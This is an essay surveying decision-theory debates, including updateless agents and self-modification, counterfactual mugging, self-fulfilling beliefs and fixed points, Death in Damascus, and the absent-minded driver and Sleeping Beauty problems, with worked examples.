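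| Action coordination | The agent is certain that its best response to one observation stays best when it chooses that response jointly with its response to another. |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0. |

Given the fairness assumption, a self-modification is worth the same as a pair of ordinary acts, the pretence now and the new response later, so it can't be worth more than the best available pair. The other assumptions imply that the agent can expect to do as well as the best pair by choosing well now and leaving the later response to its own procedure. It therefore has nothing to gain by forcing that response.

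This agent reasons about its later self without knowing what that self will do. But the assumptions are demanding, and one of them, action coordination, excludes traps like the one with the buttons. Demski and colleagues compare faith in joint argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also expect that some limit on self-modification will always be necessary, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of permanently changing itself.

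### Whether to pay once the coin has landed

Many people see no reason to give Omega $100 for the sake of something that didn't happen. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that the world in which the coin landed heads doesn't exist. An agent should commit to paying before the coin is tossed if it gets the chance, but if it is "born into" the problem after the coin has landed, it should keep its money.

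Defenders of paying reply that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you have to pay when asked. But an agent can have a reason to want a disposition without having a reason to act on it. *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz's criticism of a close relative of UDT, discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Taking both boxes guarantees the agent $1,000 more than taking one, so Schwarz considers it the rational choice. People who take only one box nearly always leave with $1 million, but on this view that is because the predictor rewards irrational people.

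In William MacAskill's bomb case, an agent can take the left box for free or the right box for $100. A predictor has put a bomb in the left box if it expected the agent to take the right one, and it makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent looks and sees a bomb in the left box. Before the agent looks, a policy of always taking the left box saves $100 and carries a risk of death so small that most people would accept it. An updateless agent would therefore take the left box and die, even though it could have survived by paying $100 for the right one.

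The best reply is a symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. Whichever way it lands, an agent that always pays ends up $9,900 ahead. A causal agent that updates on the toss gets nothing either way, so bad luck doesn't explain its worse result. It refuses to pay because, by then, paying can't cause Omega to reward it. An evidential agent might pay, since paying after heads is evidence that it would have paid after tails.

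People's intuitions also depend on how the case is described. LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that most people would pay if Omega regularly made such offers. That is weak evidence about Nesov's case, since someone who expects more offers may be thinking about future gains.

These cases show that an agent that updates and then chooses won't always endorse that method before it sees the evidence. But someone who rejects the ex ante standard once the coin has landed can accept the arithmetic and still refuse to pay. Philosophers who defend sticking to the plan call this resolute choice.

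### Keeping the mistakes in one's prior

An updateless agent never stops relying on its prior. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth objects that unless a prior captures something about reality, it is just a set of mistaken beliefs. A Bayesian with a reasonable but inaccurate prior can usually expect the evidence to correct it. An updateless agent learns the same facts but still uses its original prior to decide how much weight to give each possibility.

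This is particularly awkward in mathematics. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.3 that 2,021 is prime. Omega says that it would have paid $10,000 if the number were prime, but only to agents that would hand over $100 if it weren't. Before the agent checks, a policy of paying is worth 0.3 × $10,000 − 0.7 × $100 = $2,930. The agent then works out that 2,021 is 43 × 47. If it is updateless about mathematics as well as coins, it still pays, although 2,021 could never have been prime. Wyeth objects that such an agent might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

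The agent could start from later, better-informed credences, but it is unclear how late. Some defenders want to start before the agent existed, in case its makers reasoned about its code when deciding whether to build it. The agent would then have to choose using only what it could work out by pure reason. Wyeth thinks it makes more sense to start once the agent knows some basic facts. The agent could then make its commitments at that time, except that it can't think through every possible commitment at once.

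Wyeth prefers an evidential agent that chooses policies using everything it currently knows. This agent should do well in problems it foresees. But if it can rewrite itself as soon as someone switches it on, it may bind itself to a foolish policy before it has learned anything. Wyeth replies that giving any new agent that power is unsafe, whatever its decision theory.

### Refusing to learn what the problem is

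In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski points out that descriptions of these puzzles usually give the agent a prior that fits the problem. A real agent has to learn from experience that it is dealing with Omega, so it must start with a prior broad enough to include many other possibilities, some of which may interfere with its choice.

Suppose an agent's prior gives equal credence to living on Earth, where it will meet Omega, and to living in Lizard World. The lizards admire agents that update, and will reward the agent if its policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. A policy of paying Omega is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, the best policy is to refuse. The agent will then refuse even when it knows it is on Earth, for the sake of a reward it could receive only in Lizard World. Even if its prior credence in Lizard World were only one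 in a thousand, a reward of $5 million would be enough to make refusing the best policy.

In the discussion of Demski's essay, Dai replies that ordinary Bayesians have the same difficulty. A Bayesian might never eat an apple because it thinks a god will reward it after death for abstaining. Dai would solve both problems with a reasonable prior. Demski answers that evidence can make a Bayesian doubt the god, but can't make an updateless agent give the lizards less weight. I think Demski is right that the updateless agent is worse off, since it has to get its prior right when it knows least.

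The agent is just as unwilling to move on when Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100 over the same toss. After two years, it has paid $10,400 for the sake of a world where the coin landed heads. Its prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so it will keep paying as long as Omega keeps asking.

Demski suggests two ways to limit this. The first is to require that an agent eventually act as if it had updated on each thing it has learned, so that it pays for a while and then stops. The second is to treat the policy as a bargain between the possibilities. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will ask it to pay five times. The agent would pay every time if it maximized expected value, but only twice if it maximized the product of its final wealth after heads and its final wealth after tails. Paying twice would leave it with $20,500 after heads or $300 after tails.

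An agent that will update on evidence has a reason to make itself more updateless beforehand. Demski replies that this argument assumes the agent trusts its original prior. Suppose an AI's designers want it to act on human beliefs but can't tell which of two priors represents those beliefs. They would want the AI to find out which prior is right and then use it, even if that meant abandoning the policy that looked best when they were unsure.

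### Commitment and learning

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless agents, describes a more general trade-off. An agent that lets new information affect its actions can respond better to its circumstances, but it also gives other agents a way to manipulate it.

Suppose two drivers meet on a single-track road. A driver who gets through first gains 10, one who reverses gains nothing, and each loses 50 if they crash. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and reverses if the other keeps coming, will never crash. But anyone who knows this about her will keep coming. If she is 90 per cent confident that the other driver would give way to someone who refused to reverse, refusing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so she commits to refusing before she sees what the other driver does. If the other driver has the same prior and reasons in the same way, both refuse and they crash.

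Thinking about the other driver can have the same effect as looking, because she may conclude that he won't give way, and so give way herself. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit early, while knowing very little.

Yudkowsky replies that updateless agents need not fear information, since they react to it only as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees that they can learn whatever they like. But they must still use their priors to decide which information their actions should depend on, and no rule gets this right for every prior. Two agents with different priors may also settle on policies that work badly together.

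An agent could compromise by updating on its own calculations but not on its observations. It would then stop paying once it had factored 2,021, and would never have a reason to avoid thinking. But it would lose money in some games that depend on mathematical facts, so it might still want to commit to a policy before calculating.

### Limited computing power

The theorems in *Understanding Trust* are about agents that judge every policy by a prior they accept. An agent that is still working out the consequences of its beliefs may have no such prior. As Demski and colleagues point out, the early probabilities of a logical inductor can be almost anything, so the policy they favour will be more or less arbitrary. If the agent can see this, it has good reason to prefer a successor that relies on later, better-considered probabilities. Choosing that successor would mean giving up updatelessness,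 at least in part.

Ideally, the agent would treat its own thinking like the demonstration tosses and act on its conclusions unless it had a good reason not to. But it is hard to say what the agent observes when it only thinks. Demski and colleagues propose counting its entire state of belief as the observation. To choose a policy, the agent would then need probabilities for the belief states it might reach later, but a full description of one is far longer than any sentence to which a logical inductor currently assigns a probability. Demski and colleagues describe a modification by Sam Eisenstat that deals with the length problem, and conjecture that they could prove, under some further conditions, that such an agent endorses itself.

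A commenter on Demski's essay doubts that even UDT would choose to remain UDT, because an earlier decision may be evidence about different things from a later one. A person's choice of how to program an AI is evidence about what other people would do, while the AI's own choice a thousand years later is mainly evidence about other advanced AIs. The earlier agent may not want the later one to act on correlations that the earlier decision lacks. Demski replies that one can exclude such cases by assuming that choosing an act has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces it. The commenter agrees that this assumption would be enough, but doubts that it is usually true.

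## Beliefs about oneself that make themselves true or false

In Parfit's desert and in Omega's game, an agent's policy affects what happens because somebody predicts it. An agent's credences can also affect the facts they are about without a predictor. Hilary Greaves (2013) describes two cases. Bob is standing at the edge of a chasm, working up the courage to jump. Confidence helps him jump, and if his credence in getting across is x, his chance of doing so is also x. Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss prefers people who don't expect to succeed. She is very bad at hiding what she thinks, so if her credence in getting the promotion is x, her chance is 1 − x.

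Suppose Alice and Bob both know their own credences and how those credences affect their chances. If Bob is 30 per cent confident, his chance is also 30 per cent, so he has no reason to change his mind. If he were 90 per cent confident, his chance would be 90 per cent, and he would still have no reason to change it. If Alice is 30 per cent confident, her chance is 70 per cent, so she is too pessimistic. But if she raised her credence to 70 per cent, her chance would fall to 30 per cent. Her credence matches her chance only at 50 per cent.

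Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, imagine a boss who is certain to promote Alice if her credence that she will be promoted is below 0.5, and certain not to if it is 0.5 or higher. Whatever her credence is, she can see that it is wrong.

### Fixed points

Let f(x) be the chance that a claim will turn out true if the agent's credence in it is x. A credence x is a fixed point if f(x) = x. In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber argues that only a fixed point can be rational, provided that the agent knows f, the time and her own credence. The proof uses Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires someone who knows the chance of an event to have a credence equal to that chance. An agent with credence x can work out that the chance is f(x), so her credence should be f(x). Reaber thinks the same holds if a perfect predictor foresaw her credence and set the chance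 to match, even for a claim about the past.

Every credence is a fixed point for Bob. Alice has one fixed point with her original boss and none with the new one.

Self-referential sentences can produce the same patterns as the chasm and boss examples. "I am certain of this sentence" is true for anyone who gives it a credence of 1 and false for everyone else, so credences of 0 and 1 are both perfectly accurate. Michael Caie (2013) drew attention to sentences for which no credence is perfectly accurate, such as "my credence in this sentence is at most 0.5". This sentence is true if one's credence in it is 0.5 or lower, and false if it is higher.

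Caie concludes that an agent may do best to break the laws of probability. Suppose her penalty is the sum of the squared errors of her credences in the sentence and in its negation. If the two credences add up to 1, her lowest penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which she gets by giving each of them 0.5. If she instead gives the sentence 0.5 and its negation 0, the sentence is still true, so her credence in the negation has no error and her penalty is only 0.25.

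Konek and Levinstein would rather accept that no credence is rational here. They compare the case to a choice between two buttons, where a device reads the chooser's preferences and always makes the button she prefers pay less. No preference is right there either, and they blame the situation, not the theory of rationality. Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that an agent should suspend judgement about such a sentence. Reaber considers a related response, in which the agent's credence is the whole range from 0 to 1, but objects that such vagueness is hard to defend when the agent knows exactly what the chance is.

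Cases with no fixed point may be rare in practice. Herbert Simon showed in a 1954 paper on election forecasts that f must have at least one fixed point if it is continuous. The difference f(x) − x can't be negative when x is 0 or positive when x is 1, so it must be zero for some x from 0 to 1. This result doesn't apply to the second boss because his decision jumps at exactly 0.5. A real boss couldn't tell a credence of 0.499 from one of 0.501, so Alice's chance would fall steeply but continuously around 0.5, and at some point it would equal her credence.

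Reaber finds this reassuring but not conclusive. Suppose someone will ask Alice this evening whether her credence in some claim was above 0.5 at noon. If Alice says yes, the questioner will make the claim unlikely, and if she says no, the questioner will make it likely. Alice intends to answer honestly. She can't settle on a low credence at noon and keep it, because she will realize that her answer will make the claim likely. She can't keep a high credence either, because her answer would make the claim unlikely. The questioner doesn't have to read minds or make fine distinctions to create this problem.

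### Two accurate beliefs, one of them worse

When f has several fixed points, an agent can be accurate at more than one of them and still care a great deal which one she reaches. Suppose a singer has an audition tomorrow for a part worth £10,000. If her credence in getting it is x, her chance is

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³

Setting this equal to x gives x(2x − 1)(x − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 her nerves make her chance lower than her credence, and above 0.5 her confidence makes it higher. Suppose she repeatedly revises her credence to match the chance it would give her.

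| Revisions | Starting from 0.4 | Starting from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

She could also stay at exactly 0.5, but any small departure from it would grow by about half with each revision, because the slope of f there is 1.5. Near 0 and 1, f is almost flat, so small departures disappear. A credence of 0.01, for example, would fall to 0.0003 at the next revision.

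Whether she ends up at 0 and fails or at 1 and succeeds, she is certain of the outcome and she is right. Her penalty, measured by the squared distance from the truth, is zero in both cases, but failing costs her £10,000. If she ends up at 0, it is because she started below 0.5, not because she was wrong about how her confidence affects her singing.

Where an agent ends up depends on how she revises her belief as well as where she starts. If Alice used the singer's method with her first boss, she would alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. If she moved only halfway to the new value each time, she would reach 0.5 in one step.

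A Bayesian might say that the agent should adopt whatever credence conditionalization gives her. Reaber finds this uninformative and, in some cases, wrong. Suppose Alice doesn't yet know how her first boss makes decisions but may find out. She is 99 per cent sure that if she finds out, she will panic and drop to a credence of 0, which would guarantee her the promotion. If she doesn't panic, she will settle sensibly at 0.5. Her present credence in getting the promotion, given that she finds out, is therefore 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995. If she finds out and conditionalizes, her credence will be 0.995 but her chance of promotion will be 0.005.

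The calculation goes wrong because it assumes a panic that conditionalizing would prevent. A defender of conditionalization could reply that the agent's full evidence includes how she reacts to the news. Reaber objects that she would then have to know her new credence before she could work out what it should be. Conditionalization could still describe a good change of belief afterwards, but she couldn't use it as a method for making one.

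The difficulty disappears if Alice is certain beforehand that she will conditionalize. Her credence in promotion, conditional on finding out, must then be 0.5, because that is the only value that matches the chance it would produce. For Bob, every credence matches the chance it would produce. If he is certain that he will conditionalize, he will end up with whatever conditional credence he already had, and nothing in the rule favours a high one.

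### Beliefs about what one will choose

An agent's beliefs about its own choices can undermine or support those choices. In Death in Damascus, a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, a man learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo overnight. Death has already predicted which city he will be in and decided to wait there.

Suppose Death's predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, survival is worth 10 to the man, and the journey costs him 1. Let p be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death will be waiting there is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. A causal decision theorist treats Death's location as already settled and calculates:

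value of going to Aleppo = 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) − 1 = 8 − 8p

value of staying in Damascus = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p

If he is sure that he will stay, going looks better, by 8 to 1. If he is sure that he will go, staying looks better, by 9 to 0. So whichever he intends to do, he has a reason to do the other.

Skyrms developed a model of how such an agent might deliberate in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The agent starts with some probability of doing each act and works out the acts' expected utilities. It then makes the better-looking acts more probable, treats its new inclinations as evidence about the world, and calculates again. It stops when its probabilities no longer change, a state that Skyrms calls a deliberational equilibrium. One of his rules for the revision is:

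new probability of A = (k × old probability of A + gain from A) ÷ (k + total gain from all acts)

The gain from an act is the amount by which its expected utility exceeds the agent's current average, or zero if it doesn't. The average weights each act's expected utility by the act's current probability. A larger k represents more caution, because it makes each step smaller. If the man begins certain that he will stay, and k is 20, his probability of going rises from 0 to 0.26, then to 0.33 and 0.37. It settles at 7/16, or about 0.44, where both acts have an expected utility of 4.5.

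Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both think that deliberation should end at an equilibrium like this. Joyce argues that the agent's changing inclinations are readily available evidence about where Death is, and that it would be irrational to act before taking them into account. Suppose a man expects to stay in Damascus and therefore decides to go to Aleppo. His decision changes the evidence about where Death is, so if he left without reconsidering, he would be acting on outdated credences.

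Arntzenius holds that rational deliberation ends at this equilibrium, with the man 44 per cent inclined to go. But Joyce holds that the man may then simply pick either act, since the two are now equally good. If he goes, he may become confident as he sets off that he is going and wish he had stayed, but Joyce doesn't think this regret shows that he chose badly.

The equilibrium is still odd, because the man values each act as though he had about an even chance of escaping, while believing with probability 0.9 that Death is in the city he will choose. An evidential decision theorist would skip the deliberation and stay, since the chance of survival is 10 per cent given either act and staying avoids the journey.

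Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call choices like the man's self-frustrating and contrast them with self-reinforcing ones. Suppose that instead of Death, a friend has predicted where he will go, again with 90 per cent reliability. She has left £300 for him in Aleppo if she expected him there, or £100 in Damascus if she expected him to stay. Ignoring the cost of travel, a causal theorist calculates:

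value of going to Aleppo = £300 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = £30 + £240p

value of staying in Damascus = £100 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = £90 − £80p

Going and staying are worth the same to him when p is 0.1875. If he starts with a credence of 0.1 that he will go, going is worth £54 and staying is worth £82, so he becomes more inclined to stay. That makes it more likely that the money is in Damascus, which inclines him to stay even more, until he is certain that he will stay and expects £90. If he had started at 0.2, he would have become certain that he would go and would have expected £270.

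Like the singer, he has two stable equilibria with an unstable one between them, and his starting point determines which stable one he reaches. At the worse one, going to Aleppo looks worth only £30, so a causal decision theorist who re-examines the decision will still approve of staying. Evidential decision theorists avoid the worse equilibrium because they compare the value of going given that he goes (£270) with the value of staying given that he stays (£90).

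### Whether to believe the better outcome because it is better

If the singer can see that believing in success would make it happen, perhaps she can escape more directly by just believing it. David Velleman argues that people often have this kind of "epistemic freedom". Usually someone's evidence limits what they can reasonably believe. But if a belief will make itself true, they can adopt it before they have evidence for it, because adopting it provides the evidence. Velleman thinks intentions are beliefs of this kind, so a person who decides to go for a walk comes to believe she will go, and goes partly because she believes it.

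Reaber uses a thought experiment to show how close this is to ordinary choice. The king of Mars has captured you and made you his adviser. Every morning he sends you a prisoner's case history, and a mind reader tells him how confident you are that the prisoner will die. The king then arranges for the prisoner to be executed with exactly that probability. At first you would probably find it hard to make your credences follow your wishes. After many days, you might come to see yourself as deciding the prisoners' fates as you read their files.

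Velleman's critics, among them Rae Langton and Kieran Setiya, reply that rational beliefs must be responses to evidence, and that believing something because one would like it to be true is wishful thinking. Velleman thinks they are generalizing from cases in which the belief doesn't affect the facts. Reaber leans towards Velleman's view. An agent who isn't at a fixed point when the mind reader measures her credence is irrational, so it would be strange if moving to one were also irrational. It is also hard to see what purpose the critics' rule would serve, since her new belief will be as accurate as any that the rule would allow.

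Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, goes further and argues that when a belief is self-fulfilling, a person ought to believe whatever would be best if it were true. A pragmatic reason for a belief is a benefit of holding it, while an optimistic reason is a benefit of its being true. Suppose an eccentric offers the singer £20,000 to be certain that she will fail. She then has a strong pragmatic reason to expect failure, but her optimistic reasons still favour expecting success, because getting the part would be better than not getting it. Antill doesn't think pragmatic reasons can justify a belief.

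On this view, optimistic reasons can justify a belief because the evidence leaves a gap. Before the singer makes up her mind, she knows that a belief in success would be true, and so would a belief in failure. She will be right either way, but that gives her no reason to believe one over the other. She has no independent fact to discover, so she has to decide what the fact will be. The value of getting the part is a good reason for that decision, and her belief follows from it. Antill therefore regards a person who believes the worse alternative as making an epistemic mistake, not just an unlucky choice.

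In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr argues against this kind of freedom, using an example with the same structure as Bob's leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can do it. Velleman's supporters would let you become certain that you will succeed. Carr argues that your evidence can support a credence of 0.5 instead. The teacher's news is symmetrical between success and failure, so it would be strange if it supported certainty of either one but nothing in between. You might also know, from past experience or a brain scan, that you tend to stay uncertain in these situations, and being rational can't require you to ignore that evidence.

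Carr also reports an example from Selim Berker. A patient will recover if she believes she will, but she has evidence that 80 per cent of people with her illness don't recover. Most of us wouldn't say she is rationally required to expect to recover. Antill could answer that the other patients presumably lacked the belief that would have saved them, so the figure is weak evidence about her if she has it. This answer works only if she knows the belief would be enough.

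Antill's condition is demanding, because a belief counts as self-fulfilling only if holding it is enough to make it true for that person in those circumstances. Optimism improves many people's chances without guaranteeing success. If certainty of success gave the singer only a 60 per cent chance, certainty would not be a fixed point, and the value of the part would not justify it. Even where she does have epistemic freedom, she can choose only among beliefs that would be accurate if she held them. Someone about to jump a chasm could fall if they were wrong about which beliefs those are.

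### What accuracy should measure

Carr shows that the accuracy arguments for conditionalization can't settle the dispute, even though everyone in it wants accurate beliefs, because we can calculate the expected accuracy of a credence in two ways. We can ask how accurate the credence would be if the agent adopted it, or we can hold the agent's present view of the world fixed and ask how well the credence fits that view.

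Suppose Bob has a credence of 0.5 that he will get across. If he became certain of success, he would succeed, and his penalty would be 0. If he stayed at 0.5, his penalty would be 0.25. By this calculation he should become certain of success, or equally of failure. But if we hold his present odds fixed, certainty of success has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is worse than 0.25, so he should keep his credence at 0.5.

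Greaves and Wallace's theorem uses the calculation that holds Bob's present odds fixed. The two calculations agree when credences don't affect the facts. In cases like Bob's, where they do, an agent that chose an updating rule for the accuracy it would actually bring might reject conditionalization. If Bob's credence in success, given what he has learned about his confidence, is 0.5, conditionalization keeps him at 0.5, but a rule that made him certain of either success or failure would guarantee a perfect accuracy score.

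Carr nevertheless prefers the calculation that supports conditionalization, on the grounds that rational believers fit their beliefs to the world rather than the reverse. But Carr acknowledges that this calculation penalizes certainty of success for being wrong in situations where Bob fails, although he would never be in those situations if he were certain. The result therefore can't be the accuracy Bob should expect from adopting the belief. Carr concludes that philosophers who use this calculation can't defend conditionalization just by saying that rational belief aims at the truth, and thinks they still need to explain why anyone should care about the result.

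Konek and Levinstein distinguish the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it. On their view, an act is good if it has good effects, while a credence is good if it matches the world, whatever its effects. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record, so we shouldn't judge a belief better for bringing about what it describes.

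In another of Greaves's cases, Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that the first child is there is x, each of the ten has a 1 − 0.5x chance of coming out. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. The best she can do then is give each a credence of 0.5, for a total penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she could persuade herself that the first child isn't there, all ten would come out, and her only error would be about the child in front of her, for a penalty of 1.

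Someone who cared only about accuracy would want to take this bribe. Konek and Levinstein accept that, but they treat the choice as a practical judgement about what to bring about, like deciding whether to build a particle collider. Once Emily had taken the bribe, she would know that a child was there and that her credence of 0 was wrong. On their account, a state is epistemically irrational if the person in it ought to regard some other state as more accurate. By this standard, Emily would be irrational after taking the bribe, Alice with her first boss may only have a credence of 0.5, and Bob may have any credence.

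Joyce had given a similar reply to Caie, conceding that the incoherent credences might be worth adopting but still criticizing the resulting state. Carr thinks this reply is less convincing for self-fulfilling beliefs. After Emily takes the bribe, something is obviously wrong with what she believes. If Bob becomes certain of success, nothing is wrong with his new credence, so any fault must lie in how he came to have it. Konek and Levinstein can avoid the objection because they find no fault in Bob at all, but then they can't say why he should have conditionalized instead of jumping from 0.5 to 1.

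Their test also allows the singer a credence of 0, 0.5 or 1, since each matches the chance it produces. They would count the £10,000 as a practical reason to get herself to 1, while Antill would count getting the part as a reason to believe that she will get it. This disagreement makes little difference to what she should hope for, since neither side would call her irrational for being certain of success once she is. It matters more if she is already certain of failure. Antill would say she has overlooked a reason to believe otherwise. Konek and Levinstein would find nothing wrong with her belief, and she would have to ask what would happen if she believed something else to see what she is losing.

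## How an agent's separate decisions hold each other in a bad equilibrium

The singer's pessimism comes true because it spoils her performance. An agent can also get stuck when its beliefs don't affect its abilities, if each of its decisions is worth making only when it makes a matching decision at another time. Suppose a forgetful man books a flight to either Athens or Berlin in January, then books a hotel in one of those cities in March. By March he has forgotten where he is flying and can't find out. A holiday in Athens is worth 2 to him and one in Berlin is worth 1, but the trip is worth nothing if his hotel is in the wrong city.

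Let q be his credence, as he makes one booking, that the other is for Athens. Then:

value of booking Athens = 2q

value of booking Berlin = 1 − q

Berlin is the better choice whenever q is below 1/3. If he is certain that he always chooses Berlin, q is 0, so Berlin is worth 1 and Athens is worth 0. He books Berlin in January and again in March, and his belief about himself is accurate both times. He would rather go to Athens, but neither booking could get him there on its own.

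This is the red and green button problem with stakes one fifth as large. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) use a similar case in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* to show that the best plan is an equilibrium with oneself, but an inferior plan can be one too.

Small improvements won't get the man out of the inferior plan either. Suppose he books Athens with probability a in January and probability b in March. Then:

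value of the policy = 2ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + 3ab

If he always books Berlin, a and b are both 0, and raising either one alone lowers the value. Raising both together also lowers it at first. If both rise to p, the value is 1 − 2p + 3p², which falls from 1 to 2/3 when p is 1/3 and returns to 1 only when p is 2/3. The low point is also an equilibrium, because he is indifferent between the cities when q is 1/3, but any small change in his expectations would give him a reason to move away from it.

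### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, the agent may face the same decision twice. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home he has to leave the motorway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two junctions look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

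If he has to choose definitely between exiting and continuing, he can't get home, because whatever he does at the second junction he would already have done at the first. His best plan is to continue, which is worth 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so:

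value of the policy = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero when p is 2/3. The best policy ex ante is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each junction would be worth 1.25.

Suppose the driver cannot randomize and has decided to continue. When he comes to a junction, he knows that he will pass both of them, so he gives a credence of 1/2 to being at each. Leaving now has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. He therefore wants to change his plan, although his preferences have not changed and he always knew that he would reach a junction. But if he would leave at any junction he came to, this one must be the first, and he ought to continue.

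### Where the driver thinks he is

The driver's credence that he is at the first junction depends on his policy. If he continues with probability 2/3, then in 900 such drives he would reach the first junction 900 times and the second about 600 times. The first junction accounts for three-fifths of his arrivals, so Piccione and Rubinstein's main definition gives him a credence of 3/5 that he is there. In general:

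credence in being at the first junction = 1 ÷ (1 + p)

Credences formed this way can change even when the agent learns nothing unexpected. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) imagine a passenger whose car turns off the road at each of two junctions with probability 1/2. He can't tell the junctions apart or remember passing one. Before the car reaches the first junction, his credence that it will pass both is 1/4, so a $30 ticket that pays $100 if it does has an expected loss of $5. When he comes to a junction, his credence rises to 1/3, and the ticket has an expected gain of about $3.33.

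If he buys a ticket at every junction he reaches, he will have one ticket on the short trips, which always lose, and two on the longer trips, half of which win. This policy earns him $5 on average. His new credence is useful for deciding what to buy at a junction because it gives extra weight to trips on which he will make the decision twice. So knowing that he will want the ticket later doesn't mean he should buy it before he sets off.

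Piccione and Rubinstein also consider another method that keeps each trip's initial probability and divides it equally among the junctions on that trip. The driver has a 1/3 chance of reaching only the first junction and a 2/3 chance of reaching both, so his credence in being at the first is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

Philosophers disagree about the same choice of method in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty knows that she will wake once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and that she won't remember an earlier waking. "Thirders" think her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/3, because a third of such wakings follow heads. "Halfers" think it should stay at 1/2.

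Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet that costs halfers money. In Beauty's case, someone offers her the bet every time she wakes. She wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. With a credence of 1/2 in heads, she values the bet at 5 cents and accepts. But after tails she wakes twice, accepts both times, and loses $2, so on average she loses 45 cents. A halfer can avoid this by treating both bets as a single choice, but someone who considers each bet separately is safer as a thirder.

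Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that the driver's paradox depends on thirder beliefs. A thirder who continues with probability 2/3 values his prospects at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 when he reaches a junction, so at the junction he would turn down an offer he would have thought fair in the bar. A halfer values them at 4/3 in both places. The thirder's figure is higher at the junction because, like the passenger's, it counts the trips with two junctions twice, so it is not a forecast of how well his evening will go.

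### Changing one act at a time

The driver can still go wrong if he uses thirder beliefs to choose a new policy for the rest of his journey. Suppose he has been continuing with probability 2/3, so he has a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first junction. If he now switches to a new probability p, and keeps to it, he expects:

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This comes to 1.6 if he leaves p at 2/3 and 1.8 if he lowers it to 1/3. The only policy he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which was worth only about 1.19 when he was in the bar.

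Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), turns this into a question about self-modification. A computer program works out the best policy for the driver. At each junction he can either follow its instructions or permanently replace it with a program that continues with some other fixed probability. If he thinks he kept the original at any earlier junction, he will prefer a replacement that continues with probability 1/3. But if he makes that replacement at the first junction, he will continue with probability 1/3 at both junctions, a policy worth only 1.

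*The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry 1997) denies that the example contains any real inconsistency. The paper says, in a passage that Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their reply, that when the driver is at one junction, he can decide only what to do there. He should therefore ask whether to exit or continue at that junction, and assume that he follows his policy at the other. This is the causal rule for such cases, since his choice at one junction doesn't cause him to make the same choice at the other.

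Suppose he applies the rule to the policy of continuing with probability 2/3. Exiting now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues and this is the first junction, he will reach the second, where his policy is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If this is already the second, he will reach the motel. Continuing is therefore also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Neither act is better, so he has no reason to depart from the plan he made in the bar.

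The rule gives this result only with thirder beliefs. With the halfer's credence of 2/3, exiting would be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would abandon the best policy. The way an agent chooses has to suit the way it estimates where it is, and evidential reasoning works better with the halfer's method.

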